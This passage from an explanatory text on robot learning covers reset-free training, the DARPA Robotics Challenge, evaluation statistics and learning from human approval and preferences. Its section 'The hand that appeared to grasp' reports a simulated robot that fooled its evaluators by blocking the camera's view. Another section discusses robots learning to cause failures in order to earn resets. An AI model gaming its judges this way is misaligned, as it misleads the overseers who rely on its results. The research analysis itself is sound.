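For the peg, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the forward policy pulled the peg out and the reset policy put it back. At first the program aborted the removal close to the hole, because the reset policy could not yet insert the peg from further away. As the reset policy improved, the program aborted later, so the policy practised from greater distances. It learned to insert the peg, but a robot that practised only insertion, with the peg removed for it after every attempt, never did. The learned reset saved labour and also set the difficulty of the practice.

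### The threshold as a safety check

The threshold also serves as a safety check, because many damaging actions are hard to undo. The program checks each action before the robot performs it, and nobody has to write a list of forbidden movements. Raising the threshold makes the robot more cautious. In a small grid world, raising it from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%, and the task took no longer to solve. On the puck task, where values run from 0 to 100, a threshold of 80 cut manual resets by a third while barely reducing the reward.

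The check depends on the accuracy of the value estimate. In an unfamiliar situation, the estimate may be far too high, and the program will let the arm push the puck over the edge. An estimate that is too low does less visible harm, but it blocks a harmless action, so the robot never gets the experience that would correct the estimate. With a single value network, the puck robot failed to learn the task and still needed many manual resets.

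Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained 20 networks from different random starting points and normally aborted when the lowest of the 20 estimates fell below the threshold. This helps because the networks' estimates tend to differ in unfamiliar situations. But in the grid world, a high threshold made the robots so cautious that they stopped exploring and never solved the task. Adding more networks also doesn't help a robot recognize a danger it has never met. As the researchers acknowledge, the robot has to end up in a dangerous state, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid that state.

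Leave No Trace also notes that its method treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Q_reset measures only whether the robot can get back to the start, so an arm could bruise somebody's hand on the way and still pass the check.

### Calling for help

Leave No Trace detects that a robot is stuck by letting it try to return and fail. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, instead train a classifier to estimate whether the robot can still recover from its present state. When the estimate falls below 0.5, their program, PAINT, prompts a person to reset the scene. The person also labels the states since the last reset as recoverable or not. Every state after an unrecoverable one is also unrecoverable, so the person only has to find the first. They can do this by checking the middle of the recording,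 then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on, which takes at most 15 checks for 25,000 steps.

During training, PAINT values any step into an irreversible state below anything the robot could earn elsewhere, so the policy learns to avoid such states. In simulation, it needed 80 resets to learn to place a mug and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. Leave No Trace needed many more resets on both tasks. With PAINT, a person would have had to supply 1,021 labels for the mug task and 2,083 for the peg task.

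If the robot reaches a new kind of dead end late in training, the classifier may mistake it for a recoverable state, and the rule will then trigger a call for help very late. The delay matters more once the supervisor has turned to other work. Xie and colleagues tested PAINT only in simulation, where the program itself could supply the labels.

If a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of making an irreversible mistake and getting stuck, its chance of avoiding one for 1,000 steps is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. For 5,000 steps, the chance is below 1%. A robot that is reset every 100 steps makes mistakes at the same rate, but it loses at most the rest of one attempt each time.

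Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured this on a simulated arm that moves objects around a table. As they moved the goals closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object irretrievably on the floor rose from 10% to 95% for a robot trained without resets, but stayed at zero for one trained with resets. When they put a shelf within reach below the edge, objects fell just as often but none was lost, so the falls mattered only because the arm couldn't undo them. The difference between the two robots is partly due to the experiment's design, because nobody helped the robot without resets, whereas Leave No Trace was designed to call for a person.

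They also tried to prevent the falls by training a program to predict when recovery was about to become impossible and steer the robot away. In a simpler task, where a moving point had to get past a region that pulled it in, this cut the share of trapped runs from 63% to zero when the region was small, but only from 89% to 88% when it was large. On the table, with the edge close, the program could tell recoverable situations from unrecoverable ones about 98% of the time, yet the arm lost the object in 95% of runs with or without it. Even a version with perfect knowledge did no better, because the object was already sliding towards the edge and the arm couldn't reach round to block it. In such cases, the best the program can do is call for a person early.

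### How well robots learn without frequent resets

Sharma and colleagues built EARL, a benchmark of six simulated tasks in which a robot gets a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, typically about a thousandth as often as usual. A robot that learned both a forward policy and a reset policy closed a door in every test, as did a robot trained with frequent resets. The robot with two policies moved a mug to a target in 94% of tests, against 80% for the one with frequent resets. But it never inserted a peg, which the robot with frequent resets always did, and no method without frequent resets made progress on a set of kitchen tasks. Three years later, the method in *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024), which learns when to switch between the two policies, matched or beat frequent resets on both the door and the peg.

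Those robots learned from scratch. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked in *CRONOS* whether large pretrained vision-language-action models can also learn without frequent resets. Their simulated robots practised picking up objects and putting them down elsewhere. Between resets, each task started with the scene as the previous one had left it. The model SpatialVLA reached 65% success with a reset before every task, 25% with a reset every four tasks, and 2% with a reset every 32. A second model, OpenVLA, went from 65% to 37% to zero at the same intervals.

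Much of the loss came from objects that had drifted out of the arm's reach, after which no attempt could succeed and the robot learned nothing. Wu and colleagues added a rule that resets the scene whenever an object has fallen off the table or lies out of reach. SpatialVLA's success rose to 64%, from 14% when only the arm was returned to its usual position between tasks. The rule also gave the best results when every method was allowed the same 1,000 resets. Training the model to put objects back, in the spirit of Leave No Trace, was no better than periodic resets alone. Putting an object back was as hard to learn as the original task, and the robot could lose the object while practising. However, the rule used exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to work out from its cameras.

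On real robots, the most practical approach at present may be to have a program write the reset. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. For a task of plugging a graphics card into a motherboard, an agent wrote a routine that finds the card and slot in the camera images, pulls the card out while checking the grip force, and carries it back to a waiting position. People judged and corrected such routines once, before training began, and the robots then practised without human help. Because no one was needed at each station, the team could run eight robots side by side, which cut the time to learn to insert pins from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

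Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on several tasks, but each trial allows eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on just over 40% of them would get the same score. But each try depends on the one before, so the score also reflects how well the robot recovers from its own failures.

The system in *RADAR* (2026) plans the reset as the task in reverse, undoing the last step first. If the task succeeds but the reset fails, it plans again from the scene as it is, so a failed reset doesn't have to stop the session. But many training methods still depend on a person. *ALOE* (2026), which presents a method for improving pretrained models through practice on real robots, lists human supervision as a current limitation and automated resets as the next step.

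### What a reset teaches by accident

Some evidence suggests that always restoring the same start narrows what a robot learns. Sharma and colleagues tested finished policies on the mug task from starting positions all over the table. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance. The one trained with a forward and a reset policy lost 14.3%, and one trained by a method that deliberately varies the starting states lost 2%. Resets had kept the robot near the usual start and the goal, so it had seen little of the rest of the table.

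Wu and colleagues' results also support this. They tested SpatialVLA on scenes with touching or overlapping objects, which neither training condition had deliberately included. It succeeded in 64.3% of trials after training with a reset every four tasks, compared with 55.2% with a reset before every task. The gains for OpenVLA and for cluttered scenes were smaller, at about four percentage points. Demonstrations can leave a similar bias. People usually record them with the arm starting from one fixed pose, and returning the arm to that pose between tasks raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 points when resets came every four tasks.

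So fewer resets make learning harder but can make the result more robust. Varied resets may make learning somewhat easier and the result somewhat more robust. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* that training in simulation stalls when the robot keeps revisiting a narrow set of situations, and that starting it from many different arrangements of robot and object lets it learn much longer tasks. This is easy in a simulator, which can place objects anywhere.

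If a reset always follows failure, the robot could learn to cause failures. Suppose a fresh start has a value of 0.6 and the program records the reset as an ordinary step from a jammed connector to that fresh start. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, jamming the connector is then worth 0.54. If continuing with a badly held connector is worth only 0.4, the robot will learn to jam it. The usual safeguard is to end the episode at the reset, so that no value passes back from the next episode. PAINT goes further by giving irreversible states the lowest value of all.

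Nobody seems to have tested directly whether robots pick up this habit. The nearest evidence is mildly reassuring. In one of Wu and colleagues' conditions, every reset during training followed the loss of an object, yet the robot's success rate kept rising. They did not report whether the robot also became more careless with the objects.

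## Timed runs: the DARPA Robotics Challenge and today's robot tests

Manually resetting a robot during training takes a laboratory some labour, but at the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015, a team that did so lost at least ten of its sixty minutes. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched the contest after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, where robots had been of little help. It wanted robots that could work in damaged buildings while people supervised them from elsewhere. Krotkov and colleagues give the official account in a chapter of *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, edited by Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma (2018).

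### An hour on the course

Twenty-three teams brought robots to a fairground in Pomona, California. Each team had one run a day for two days, and the better run counted. The eight tasks were worth a point each. The robot had to drive a small vehicle between barriers, get out of it, go through a door, open a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, get past some rubble and climb four steps. The remaining task was a surprise. On the first day the robot had to operate a large electrical switch, and on the second it had to move a plug from one socket to another. The robots ran on batteries, without a safety line. Their operators could not see the course, and nobody on the field was allowed to tell them anything except that they had scored.

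The judges ranked teams by points and broke ties by when each team scored its last point, so later failed attempts did not lower a team's rank.

DARPA also deliberately degraded the radio link. While a robot worked on the valve, the wall, the surprise task or the rubble, its operators had a permanent connection of only 9,600 bits per second, which takes 83 seconds to send a 100-kilobyte photograph. Faster data came from the robot in one-second bursts, separated by blackouts of up to 30 seconds. The blackouts grew shorter during the run and stopped after about 45 minutes, so a team that had to steer every movement could still score near the end, though a robot that could continue by itself during a blackout saved time.

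Most teams divided the work between operator and software in a similar way, as Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* An operator marked the valve in a camera image, software worked out its exact position, and the robot turned it. Software also planned the walking robots' footsteps, which the operator could adjust. Ferrell and Sheridan had proposed a similar arrangement in 1967 for communication links with a delay.

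Krotkov and colleagues list these results for the first seven teams:

| Place | Team | Tasks completed | Time of last point (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KAIST | 8 | 44:28 |
| 2 | IHMC Robotics | 8 | 50:26 |
| 3 | Tartan Rescue | 8 | 55:15 |
| 4 | NimbRo Rescue | 7 | 34:00 |
| 5 | RoboSimian | 7 | 47:59 |
| 6 | MIT | 7 | 50:25 |
| 7 | WPI-CMU | 7 | 56:06 |

In informal tests, a person who wasn't especially fit did all eight tasks in about two minutes, roughly twenty times as fast as the winner. Krotkov and colleagues attribute the gap to the time operators needed to understand the scene before giving an instruction and to the robots' slow movement afterward. Better cameras might reduce the first delay and better motors the second, but a finishing time doesn't show how much each delay contributed.

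### Falls and operator errors

Robots fell 26 times in the official runs, slightly more than one fall for every two runs. DARPA had announced a year earlier that nobody would be allowed to help a robot that fell or got stuck. Under the final rules, however, a team could pick its robot up, but at least ten minutes had to pass before the run resumed.

CHIMP, Tartan Rescue's tracked robot, was the only one that got up by itself after a fall. It looked almost impossible to tip over, but it fell halfway through the door and jammed its legs in the frame, as Popular Science reported in *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*. It eventually freed itself and finished all eight tasks at 55:15. With a reset, it would have run out of time before the last task, unless the struggle in the doorway took more than five minutes.

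Atkeson and colleagues asked the teams what had gone wrong. All of the top six teams reported a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Operator errors accounted for "a large fraction" of the errors across the teams, though the study gives no count. The evidence consists of voluntary reports and videos, and teams may find it easier to admit an operator's mistake than a design flaw. Still, the researchers concluded that the operators were the problem, although they had entered the contest thinking it was the robots.

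There was no sign that any robot in the DARPA Robotics Challenge fell because it was moving too fast, but operators made mistakes when they hurried under time pressure. Other failures had nothing to do with the operators. Three of the leading teams had software bugs that months of practice on replica courses had not exposed. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and another team's robot fell because its estimate of the ground height was off by four centimetres.

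Atkeson's team, WPI-CMU, had decided to go slowly and avoid falls. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) describes a controller that checked for signs of an imminent failure, stopped the robot and let the remote supervisor intervene. When the robot began to push itself over while drilling, for example, the controller froze it and the operator moved it back to a stable position. The robot did not fall in either run, and the team came seventh.

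Atkeson and colleagues argue that, of the teams that attempted every task, only WPI-CMU and Tartan Rescue would have got through both days if nobody had been able to reach the robots. This conclusion favors the people who drew it, but the standard is reasonable for robots meant to work in a radioactive building. By that standard, the best teams were the ones that placed third and seventh in the timed runs.

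### Two ways to charge for help

DARPA imposed a fixed ten-minute penalty for touching the robot, whether it needed one push or five people to lift it. Remote help had no stated penalty, but the communications blackouts made it slow.

The organisers of Beijing's humanoid half-marathon announced that they would multiply a remote-controlled robot's running time by 1.2 before adding any penalties, as Sun (2025) reports in *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*. A self-navigating robot's result would be its actual running time plus any penalties. Operators had to stay in their vehicle unless they needed to get out, and could no longer follow the robot. Li (2026) adds in *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号* that people could assist the self-navigating robots in only four kinds of situation.

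The fastest robot in the 21-kilometre race in April 2026 ran under remote control and took 48 minutes and 19 seconds, The Straits Times reported in *Droids ran a half-marathon this weekend in record time* (2026). The 1.2 multiplier for remote control raised its time to 57:59, so a self-navigating robot that had taken 50:26 won. The remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to win.

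It had also crashed into a barricade less than 200 metres from the line, and people had helped it up. (Macao News, in *Shenzhen's Honor robot smashes the human world record at the Beijing half-marathon* (2026), says that this happened to the winner. Both robots were the same model, from the same company.)

The time penalty adds ten minutes to a 50-minute run, the same as one reset at the DARPA finals, and 36 minutes to a three-hour run. The full penalty applies whether an operator steers all the way or only at the sharp bends, so the multiplier gives teams in the remote-controlled category no reason to steer less. It does reward them for switching to the autonomous category, and about two in five robots ran autonomously in 2026, compared with none the year before. It is hard to tell how much of that increase was due to the multiplier, because the robots had also improved so much since 2025,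 when the winning time was two hours and 40 minutes.

### Four measures from one log

A laboratory that tests a robot has to make similar choices about what to time and how to count help. Suppose an arm makes six attempts to insert a plug, with a limit of 60 seconds each, and somebody resets the scene for 20 seconds after every attempt:

| Attempt | Length | Result | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
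| 1 | 20 s | plug in | none |
| 2 | 30 s | plug in | none |
| 3 | 60 s | out of time | none |
| 4 | 40 s | plug in | takeover after 15 s |
| 5 | 40 s | plug in | none |
| 6 | 50 s | failed | stop after 50 s |

The arm ran for 240 seconds, and the whole session, with resets, took 360.

**Success within a time limit** is the share of attempts that reach the goal before time runs out. Here it is 4 out of 6, or 67%. If only unaided successes count, it is 50%. With a limit of 30 seconds, the last four attempts would have failed, and the rate would be 33%.

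**Throughput** is the number of successes per hour. Four successes in six minutes make 40 an hour, but if resets took two of those minutes, a laboratory that leaves them out can report 60.

**Time to first intervention** is how long the robot runs before somebody has to step in. The takeover came 15 seconds into the fourth attempt, after 110 seconds of running in the first three attempts, so the time to first intervention is 125 seconds, or 185 seconds counting the three resets.

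**Interventions per hour** counts stops and takeovers. Two in six minutes make 20 an hour, or 30 per hour of running.

These figures are all correct, but comparing them between laboratories means little unless both used the same time limit, counted resets the same way and agreed on whether a rescued attempt was a success.

Throughput depends on both speed and reliability, so a figure such as RECAP's doubled completions per hour doesn't show which of the two improved. Throughput can also rank a robot that does little above one that does more. Measured up to each team's last point, KAIST completed 10.8 tasks per hour at the DARPA finals and NimbRo Rescue completed 12.4. Team Hector scored its only point after 2 minutes and 44 seconds, which gives it a higher rate of 22. Dividing by the full hour avoids this problem, but it also removes any credit for finishing early.

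The measures of intervention depend on the supervisor as well as the robot. A robot arm would seem less capable than it is if a nervous operator took over at every wobble, and more independent if the operator had stopped paying attention. Counting interventions also ignores their length, so a tap on the SpaceMouse counts as much as half a minute of steering. Lin and colleagues measured the share of steps under human control for HIL-SERL, which accounts for length but not for how often the operator had to react.

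Speed also affects the hourly intervention count. If the arm made the same six attempts twice as fast, with the same two interventions, it would need twice as many interventions per hour but the same number per plug inserted. Somebody deciding how many robots one person can supervise needs the hourly rate, but interventions per success are fairer for comparing two policies.

### What 18 successes out of 20 can show

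At the DARPA finals, each team had only two runs. A robot that falls in half its runs would have a one-in-four chance of not falling in either. Krotkov and colleagues accept that chance played a significant role in the ranking. They think ten or more runs per team would have made the ranking more reliable, but the event would have taken two weeks.

Laboratories commonly run more trials than that, though often not many more. Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, or 90%. Its underlying success rate, p, is the share it would reach over an endless series of such trials, and 20 of them only narrow it down. If the trials are independent, the share of successes in 20 trials varies around p with a standard deviation of

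√(p(1 − p)/20)

and falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. A 95% interval contains every value of p for which a result of 90% would be within that distance.

At p = 0.70 the standard deviation is 0.102, and 1.96 times that is 0.20. A result of 0.90 is therefore just within reach of a robot that really succeeds 70% of the time. At p = 0.97 the standard deviation is 0.038, and 1.96 times that is 0.075. Such a robot can drop as low as 0.895, so 0.90 is again just within reach. The interval runs from about 70% to 97%. (Statisticians call this the Wilson interval. A stricter method, which doesn't rely on the bell-curve approximation, gives 68% to 99%.)

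The interval is lopsided because a success rate cannot exceed 100% and results vary less when p is close to that limit. Even with 20 successes out of 20, the interval would start at 84%. If a rival method scores 15 out of 20, its interval runs from 53% to 89%, and the first robot's three extra successes are weak evidence that it is better. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval shrinks to between 85% and 93%. Those trials would take three hours and 20 minutes at a minute each, including the reset, which is one reason automatic resets matter for testing as well as training.

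This calculation accounts only for chance variation under fixed conditions. Several teams in Pomona found that behaviours that had worked reliably at home failed on a supposedly identical course. A robot with 180 successes on one table may do much worse on the next, so it is better to run some of the 200 trials on other tables.

### When time runs out during training

A time limit also affects what a robot learns, because the training program must treat a time-out either as a failure or as simply the point where the recording stopped. Pardo and colleagues drew attention to this difference in 2018.

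Suppose the arm has just moved the connector over the slot when the 60 seconds end. The program's estimate for that movement is 0.7, and the best next action from the new position has a value of 0.8. There is no reward yet. With the Q-learning rule, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is:

Time-out as failure: 0.7 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.7) = 0.35

Time-out as a cut: 0.7 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8 − 0.7) = 0.71

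If the program treats the time-out as a failure, it gives the future a value of zero, which halves its estimate of a good movement's value. If it treats the time-out as a cut, it uses its estimate of what would have followed had the arm continued.

The first answer is especially harmful when the robot cannot sense the time left. The same movement over the same slot then leads to 0.72 early in an attempt and to zero at the end. If a quarter of the recorded examples come from the last moment, the estimate settles around 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54. The estimate falls most for positions the arm tends to reach late, which are often the ones closest to success.

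In most training sessions, it is better to record a timeout as a cut, since the time limit exists only to give the robot a fresh start. The program must then use the value of the arm's last position before the reset. If it used the value of the starting position after the reset, the robot could learn to wait for the time limit. When an attempt ends because the connector is bent beyond use, the program should record a failure, since the attempt could not have continued.

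Sometimes the deadline is part of the task, as it was in Pomona, where a robot earned no points for opening a valve in the 61st minute. In that case a time-out should count as a failure, but the policy also needs the remaining time as an input. It can then learn to regrasp a badly held connector when it has 40 seconds left and to try a hurried push when it has only three seconds left.

### What people judge when they don't use a clock

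In the log above, two 40-second attempts count the same even if the arm scraped the connector along the slot in one of them. The DARPA scoring rules had a similar problem. A robot earned the point for getting out of the vehicle once it was standing or lying completely inside a marked area, and at least one robot earned it by falling out.

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 methods of judging what a robot does, which they call verifiers. Some rely on a person, others on a written rule, a trained network or signals from within the robot's own policy. They find that verdicts that are easy to produce, early and frequent tend to reveal the least about whether the robot did the task. A rule like the one for leaving the vehicle takes almost no effort to apply, but is only as good as its wording. A person can notice that falling out was not what anyone intended,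 but people are slow and don't always agree.

The survey distinguishes four roles for the human verifier. One is to compare two attempts and say which was better. In RoboArena, a system for testing robot policies, people compare policies without knowing which is which, and the system combines their preferences into a ranking. This would catch the scraped connector. However, a ranking doesn't show how often the leading policy succeeds, and it is as affected by chance as any other test. A policy preferred in 18 of 20 comparisons has the same interval of 70% to 97% for its underlying share of wins.

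A person can also score a single attempt. In reward sketching, they watch the recording and draw a curve between 0 and 1 that shows the robot's progress at each moment. Flat stretches in the curve show where the robot lost time, which can't be seen from the total time alone.

The third role is to intervene during the attempt. The survey treats a takeover as both a correction and a judgment of the robot's behaviour, so a log of interventions is also an evaluation, which depends on the supervisor as already described.

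The last and newest role is judging generated video. Real trials take up robots and people's time, so some laboratories run the policy inside a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen if the robot followed the policy. A person then judges whether the generated attempt ends in the same success or failure as the real one would have. In VeoEval, for instance, people score each generated attempt for success. In GigaWorld-1, they rate each attempt on a four-level scale that combines the robot's success with the realism of the video, and a second model learns to predict these ratings so that it can rate more videos than people could watch.

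Generated trials make large samples practical, and 900 successes in 1,000 would narrow the confidence interval to between 88% and 92%. But that interval is for the success rate in generated video. If the world model shows a plug sliding into a slot when it would have jammed in reality, running more generated trials will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

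## Scoring instead of steering: TAMER and learning from approval

A person's judgement can train a robot as well as test it. In the simplest arrangement, the trainer watches the robot and presses one button for approval and another for disapproval. This is easy for the trainer, but the program must work out which movement a press refers to and how it should affect the robot's next choice.

### How TAMER works

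*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. TAMER treats each press as a sample of a function H(s, a), the trainer's approval of action a in situation s. The program keeps an estimate of that function, Ĥ(s, a), and repeats a short cycle at every step.

It first adds up the presses since the last step to get a number h, which is positive for approval and negative for disapproval. If h isn't zero, the program corrects its estimate for the action the robot has just taken:

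Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)]

TAMER predicts the trainer's approval for each available action, and the robot takes the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer pressed nothing, the estimate stays the same, since the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

The rule resembles Sarsa and Q-learning but has no γ term, so no value passes back from later steps. Knox and Stone argue that a trainer has already taken the later steps into account. When an arm backs away from the slot to get a better grip on the connector, a trainer can approve of the retreat at once, while a reward for finished insertions would come much later.

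In practice, the trainer's disapproval makes a robot explore even if it always takes the highest-scoring action, because each bad mark lowers that action's estimate until another action has a higher one. This doesn't help the robot find a good action that the trainer has never thought of.

### One delayed press

When a robot acts several times a second, a trainer's press arrives after the robot has started another action. TAMER therefore spreads each press over the recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer meant each one. In one experiment, Knox and Stone assumed that a press refers to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely.

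Suppose the arm in the plug session chose a new movement every 0.15 seconds, and the trainer pressed "good" (h = 1) just as a movement ended. The window is 0.4 seconds long, so a movement that fills 0.15 seconds of it gets a credit of 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375.

| Movement | Seconds before the press | Time inside the window | Credit | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shift left | 0.60 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
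| lower | 0.45 to 0.30 | 0.15 s | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| tilt | 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.10 s | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| push | 0.15 to 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program had predicted approval of 0.375 × 0.20 + 0.375 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.225, so the press exceeded the prediction by 0.775. With α = 0.5, each estimate rises by 0.5 × 0.775 × its credit. The push gets no credit, because nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds.

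If the trainer meant the lowering, the shift and the tilt have received praise they didn't earn. Over many presses this tends to even out, provided that different movements come before and after the lowering. If the arm always tilts straight after it lowers, the program can't separate the two. (The example also gives each movement its own estimate. Knox and Stone's program calculated approval from features of the situation, so that praise carried over to similar situations.)

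Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris by signaling approval. The program made less than one move a second, so delays in their feedback hardly mattered. By the third game it was clearing about 66 lines per game. The best programs that learned from ordinary reward, without a trainer, eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but they needed thousands of games and had learned nothing in the first hundred. In a second test, 19 people used TAMER to train a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. TAMER did better than a standard program learning from ordinary reward for about five attempts, after which a well-tuned version of the standard program caught up.

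### Praise that depends on past behaviour

TAMER's function H does not account for how well the robot did before. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a robot improves, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, using a virtual dog that had to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. Online participants scored every step on a slider from −50, representing a mild electric shock, to +50, representing praise and treats.

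In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green, others a mediocre dog that took a detour, and others a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The average score for the same first step was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been mediocre and −10.8 if it had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people roughly score an action's advantage over what the learner usually does:

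A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of carrying on as usual. When the connector is resting on the rim of the slot, a hard push might have a value of 0.2, a slow push 0.5 and a gentle wiggle 0.8. While the arm nearly always pushes hard, a slow push earns +0.3 and a wiggle +0.6. Once the arm nearly always wiggles, a slow push earns −0.3 and a wiggle about zero, so the best movement gets less praise as the arm makes it more reliably.

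The experiment clearly shows that scores depend on past behaviour, but the scores fit the formula only loosely. A mediocre dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet people gave it −18.3. They may have been punishing it for failing to improve after two rounds of training.

### Two ways to misread a score

TAMER can lose a learned behavior when the trainer's praise for it weakens. Suppose its estimates for the wiggle and the slow push are 0.6 and 0.3, matching the trainer's early scores. The trainer has since got used to the wiggle and now gives it only +0.1. With α = 0.5, the wiggle's estimate falls to 0.35 after one such press and to 0.225 after a second. The slow push is still at 0.3, so the arm goes back to it, even though every press was praise.

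MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many quick button presses to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both together, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it with a single press, and it drove off, because one press was weaker praise than its program had learned to predict.

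A different mistake is to treat the scores as ordinary reward and maximise their total. Say the trainer gives +1 whenever the arm moves the connector to the slot, −0.5 when it backs away, and +1 for pushing the plug in, which ends the attempt. With γ = 0.9, the two plans are worth:

Approach and insert: 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

Approach and back away, forever: (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.81) = 2.9

The divisor appears because the same two steps repeat forever, with each round counting 0.81 times as much as the one before. The arm earns more by never plugging in the cable. Insertion becomes the better plan only if the trainer scores every retreat below about −0.7, which few people would think to check. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which learners often fell into such "positive reward cycles". TAMER avoids this trap because it compares only the next score. When the connector is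 at the slot, inserting scores +1 and backing away scores −0.5, so the arm inserts it.

MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), does not estimate approval. Each press directly changes how likely the recent actions are, in proportion to the strength of the press. Faint praise for the wiggle makes it slightly more likely, and silence changes nothing, so a trainer can stop pressing once the robot has learned. The TurtleBot learned five behaviours this way, each in under two minutes. One of the researchers did the training, using the strategies COACH was designed for, so the comparison with TAMER probably favours COACH.

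COACH's convergence guarantee was also weaker than it looked. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed COACH with three kinds of trainer: one who scores advantage, one who scores like a reward function and one who marks actions as right or wrong. COACH could learn a poor policy from all three. They proposed an episodic variant and proved that it converges for each kind of trainer.

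### Comparing clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one, calls it a tie or skips the pair. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips much more consistently than they give absolute scores. Rising standards should also affect comparisons less, since the person judges both clips by the same standard.

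From these choices the program trains a reward predictor, a network that assigns a reward to every step. If the predicted rewards add up to R₁ in the first clip and R₂ in the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses the first clip is 73%. Allowing for people answering at random 10% of the time lowers it to 71%. If the person chooses the second clip, training lowers the predicted rewards in the first and raises those in the second. Meanwhile the robot practises by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the predictor's output as its reward.

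A person takes three to five seconds to compare each pair, and the robot can practise for hours between answers. On eight simulated robotics tasks, robots trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task nobody had supplied a reward for.

People have to keep giving answers while the robot learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the predictor captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally went on endlessly.

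### The hand that appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

The robot can learn to appear to grasp an object without representing the evaluator or intending to deceive anyone. People preferred the clips that looked like grasps, the predictor learned to reward that look, and the policy moved towards whatever the predictor rewarded. Covering an object from the camera's side is presumably easier than closing the fingers around it, so a robot experimenting at random would find it sooner.

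The allowance for random answers doesn't protect against this, because it accounts for occasional wrong key presses, and these evaluators were fooled in the same way whenever the hand covered the object. More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the predictor's error. OpenAI solved the problem for this task by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, but someone first had to notice that the robot was holding nothing.

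Approval given by pressing a button has the same weakness, as does HIL-SERL's success classifier. Any learner that depends on judgements improves at whatever the person or classifier judging it can detect. That may be enough for a task whose result is plainly visible.

### Asking less often

Christiano and colleagues needed people to judge less than 1% of the robot's experience. They tried to pick the most useful questions by showing people the pairs on which several predictors disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

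A more recent attempt had a similar result. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) limited a robot to a fixed number of questions. Their method, SPARQ, asks for help only when the robot's progress has worsened or stalled for a set number of steps, then waits before asking again. They tested it on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program standing in for the person.

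| When the robot asks | Final success | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| never | 61% | 0% |
| at every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| at random | 100% | 12.6% |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ halved the number of questions without any loss, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, where help is useful at almost any moment. They expect the rule to matter more on harder tasks, which they haven't tried. The stand-in answered each question by choosing the robot's next action, so the experiment is better evidence about budgets for corrections than about budgets for approval.

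### Models as judges

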